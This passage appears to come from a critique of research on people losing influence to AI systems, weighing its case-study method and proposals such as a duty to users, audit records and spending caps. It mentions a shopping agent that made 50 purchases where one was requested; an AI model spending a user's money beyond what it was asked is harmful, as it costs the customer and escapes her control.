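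Their method is also limited because four histories, which the researchers chose from the United States and Europe, can show that a pattern is possible but not how often it occurs. The researchers describe what would count against their account, such as a case in which people easily regained influence after losing it in all three areas, but they did not search systematically for such cases.

Of their proposals, the duty to users and the audit record would do the most for a customer whose agent made 50 purchases instead of one. The duty would give her someone to claim against, and the record would help her prove what went wrong. But it would be hard to divide the duty between the AI company, which knows how the model works, and the broker, which sees only the orders. Spending limits avoid that problem because a broker could enforce a cap of $500 a day without understanding the agent. With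 that cap, the agent would have spent $500 of her money instead of $5,000.
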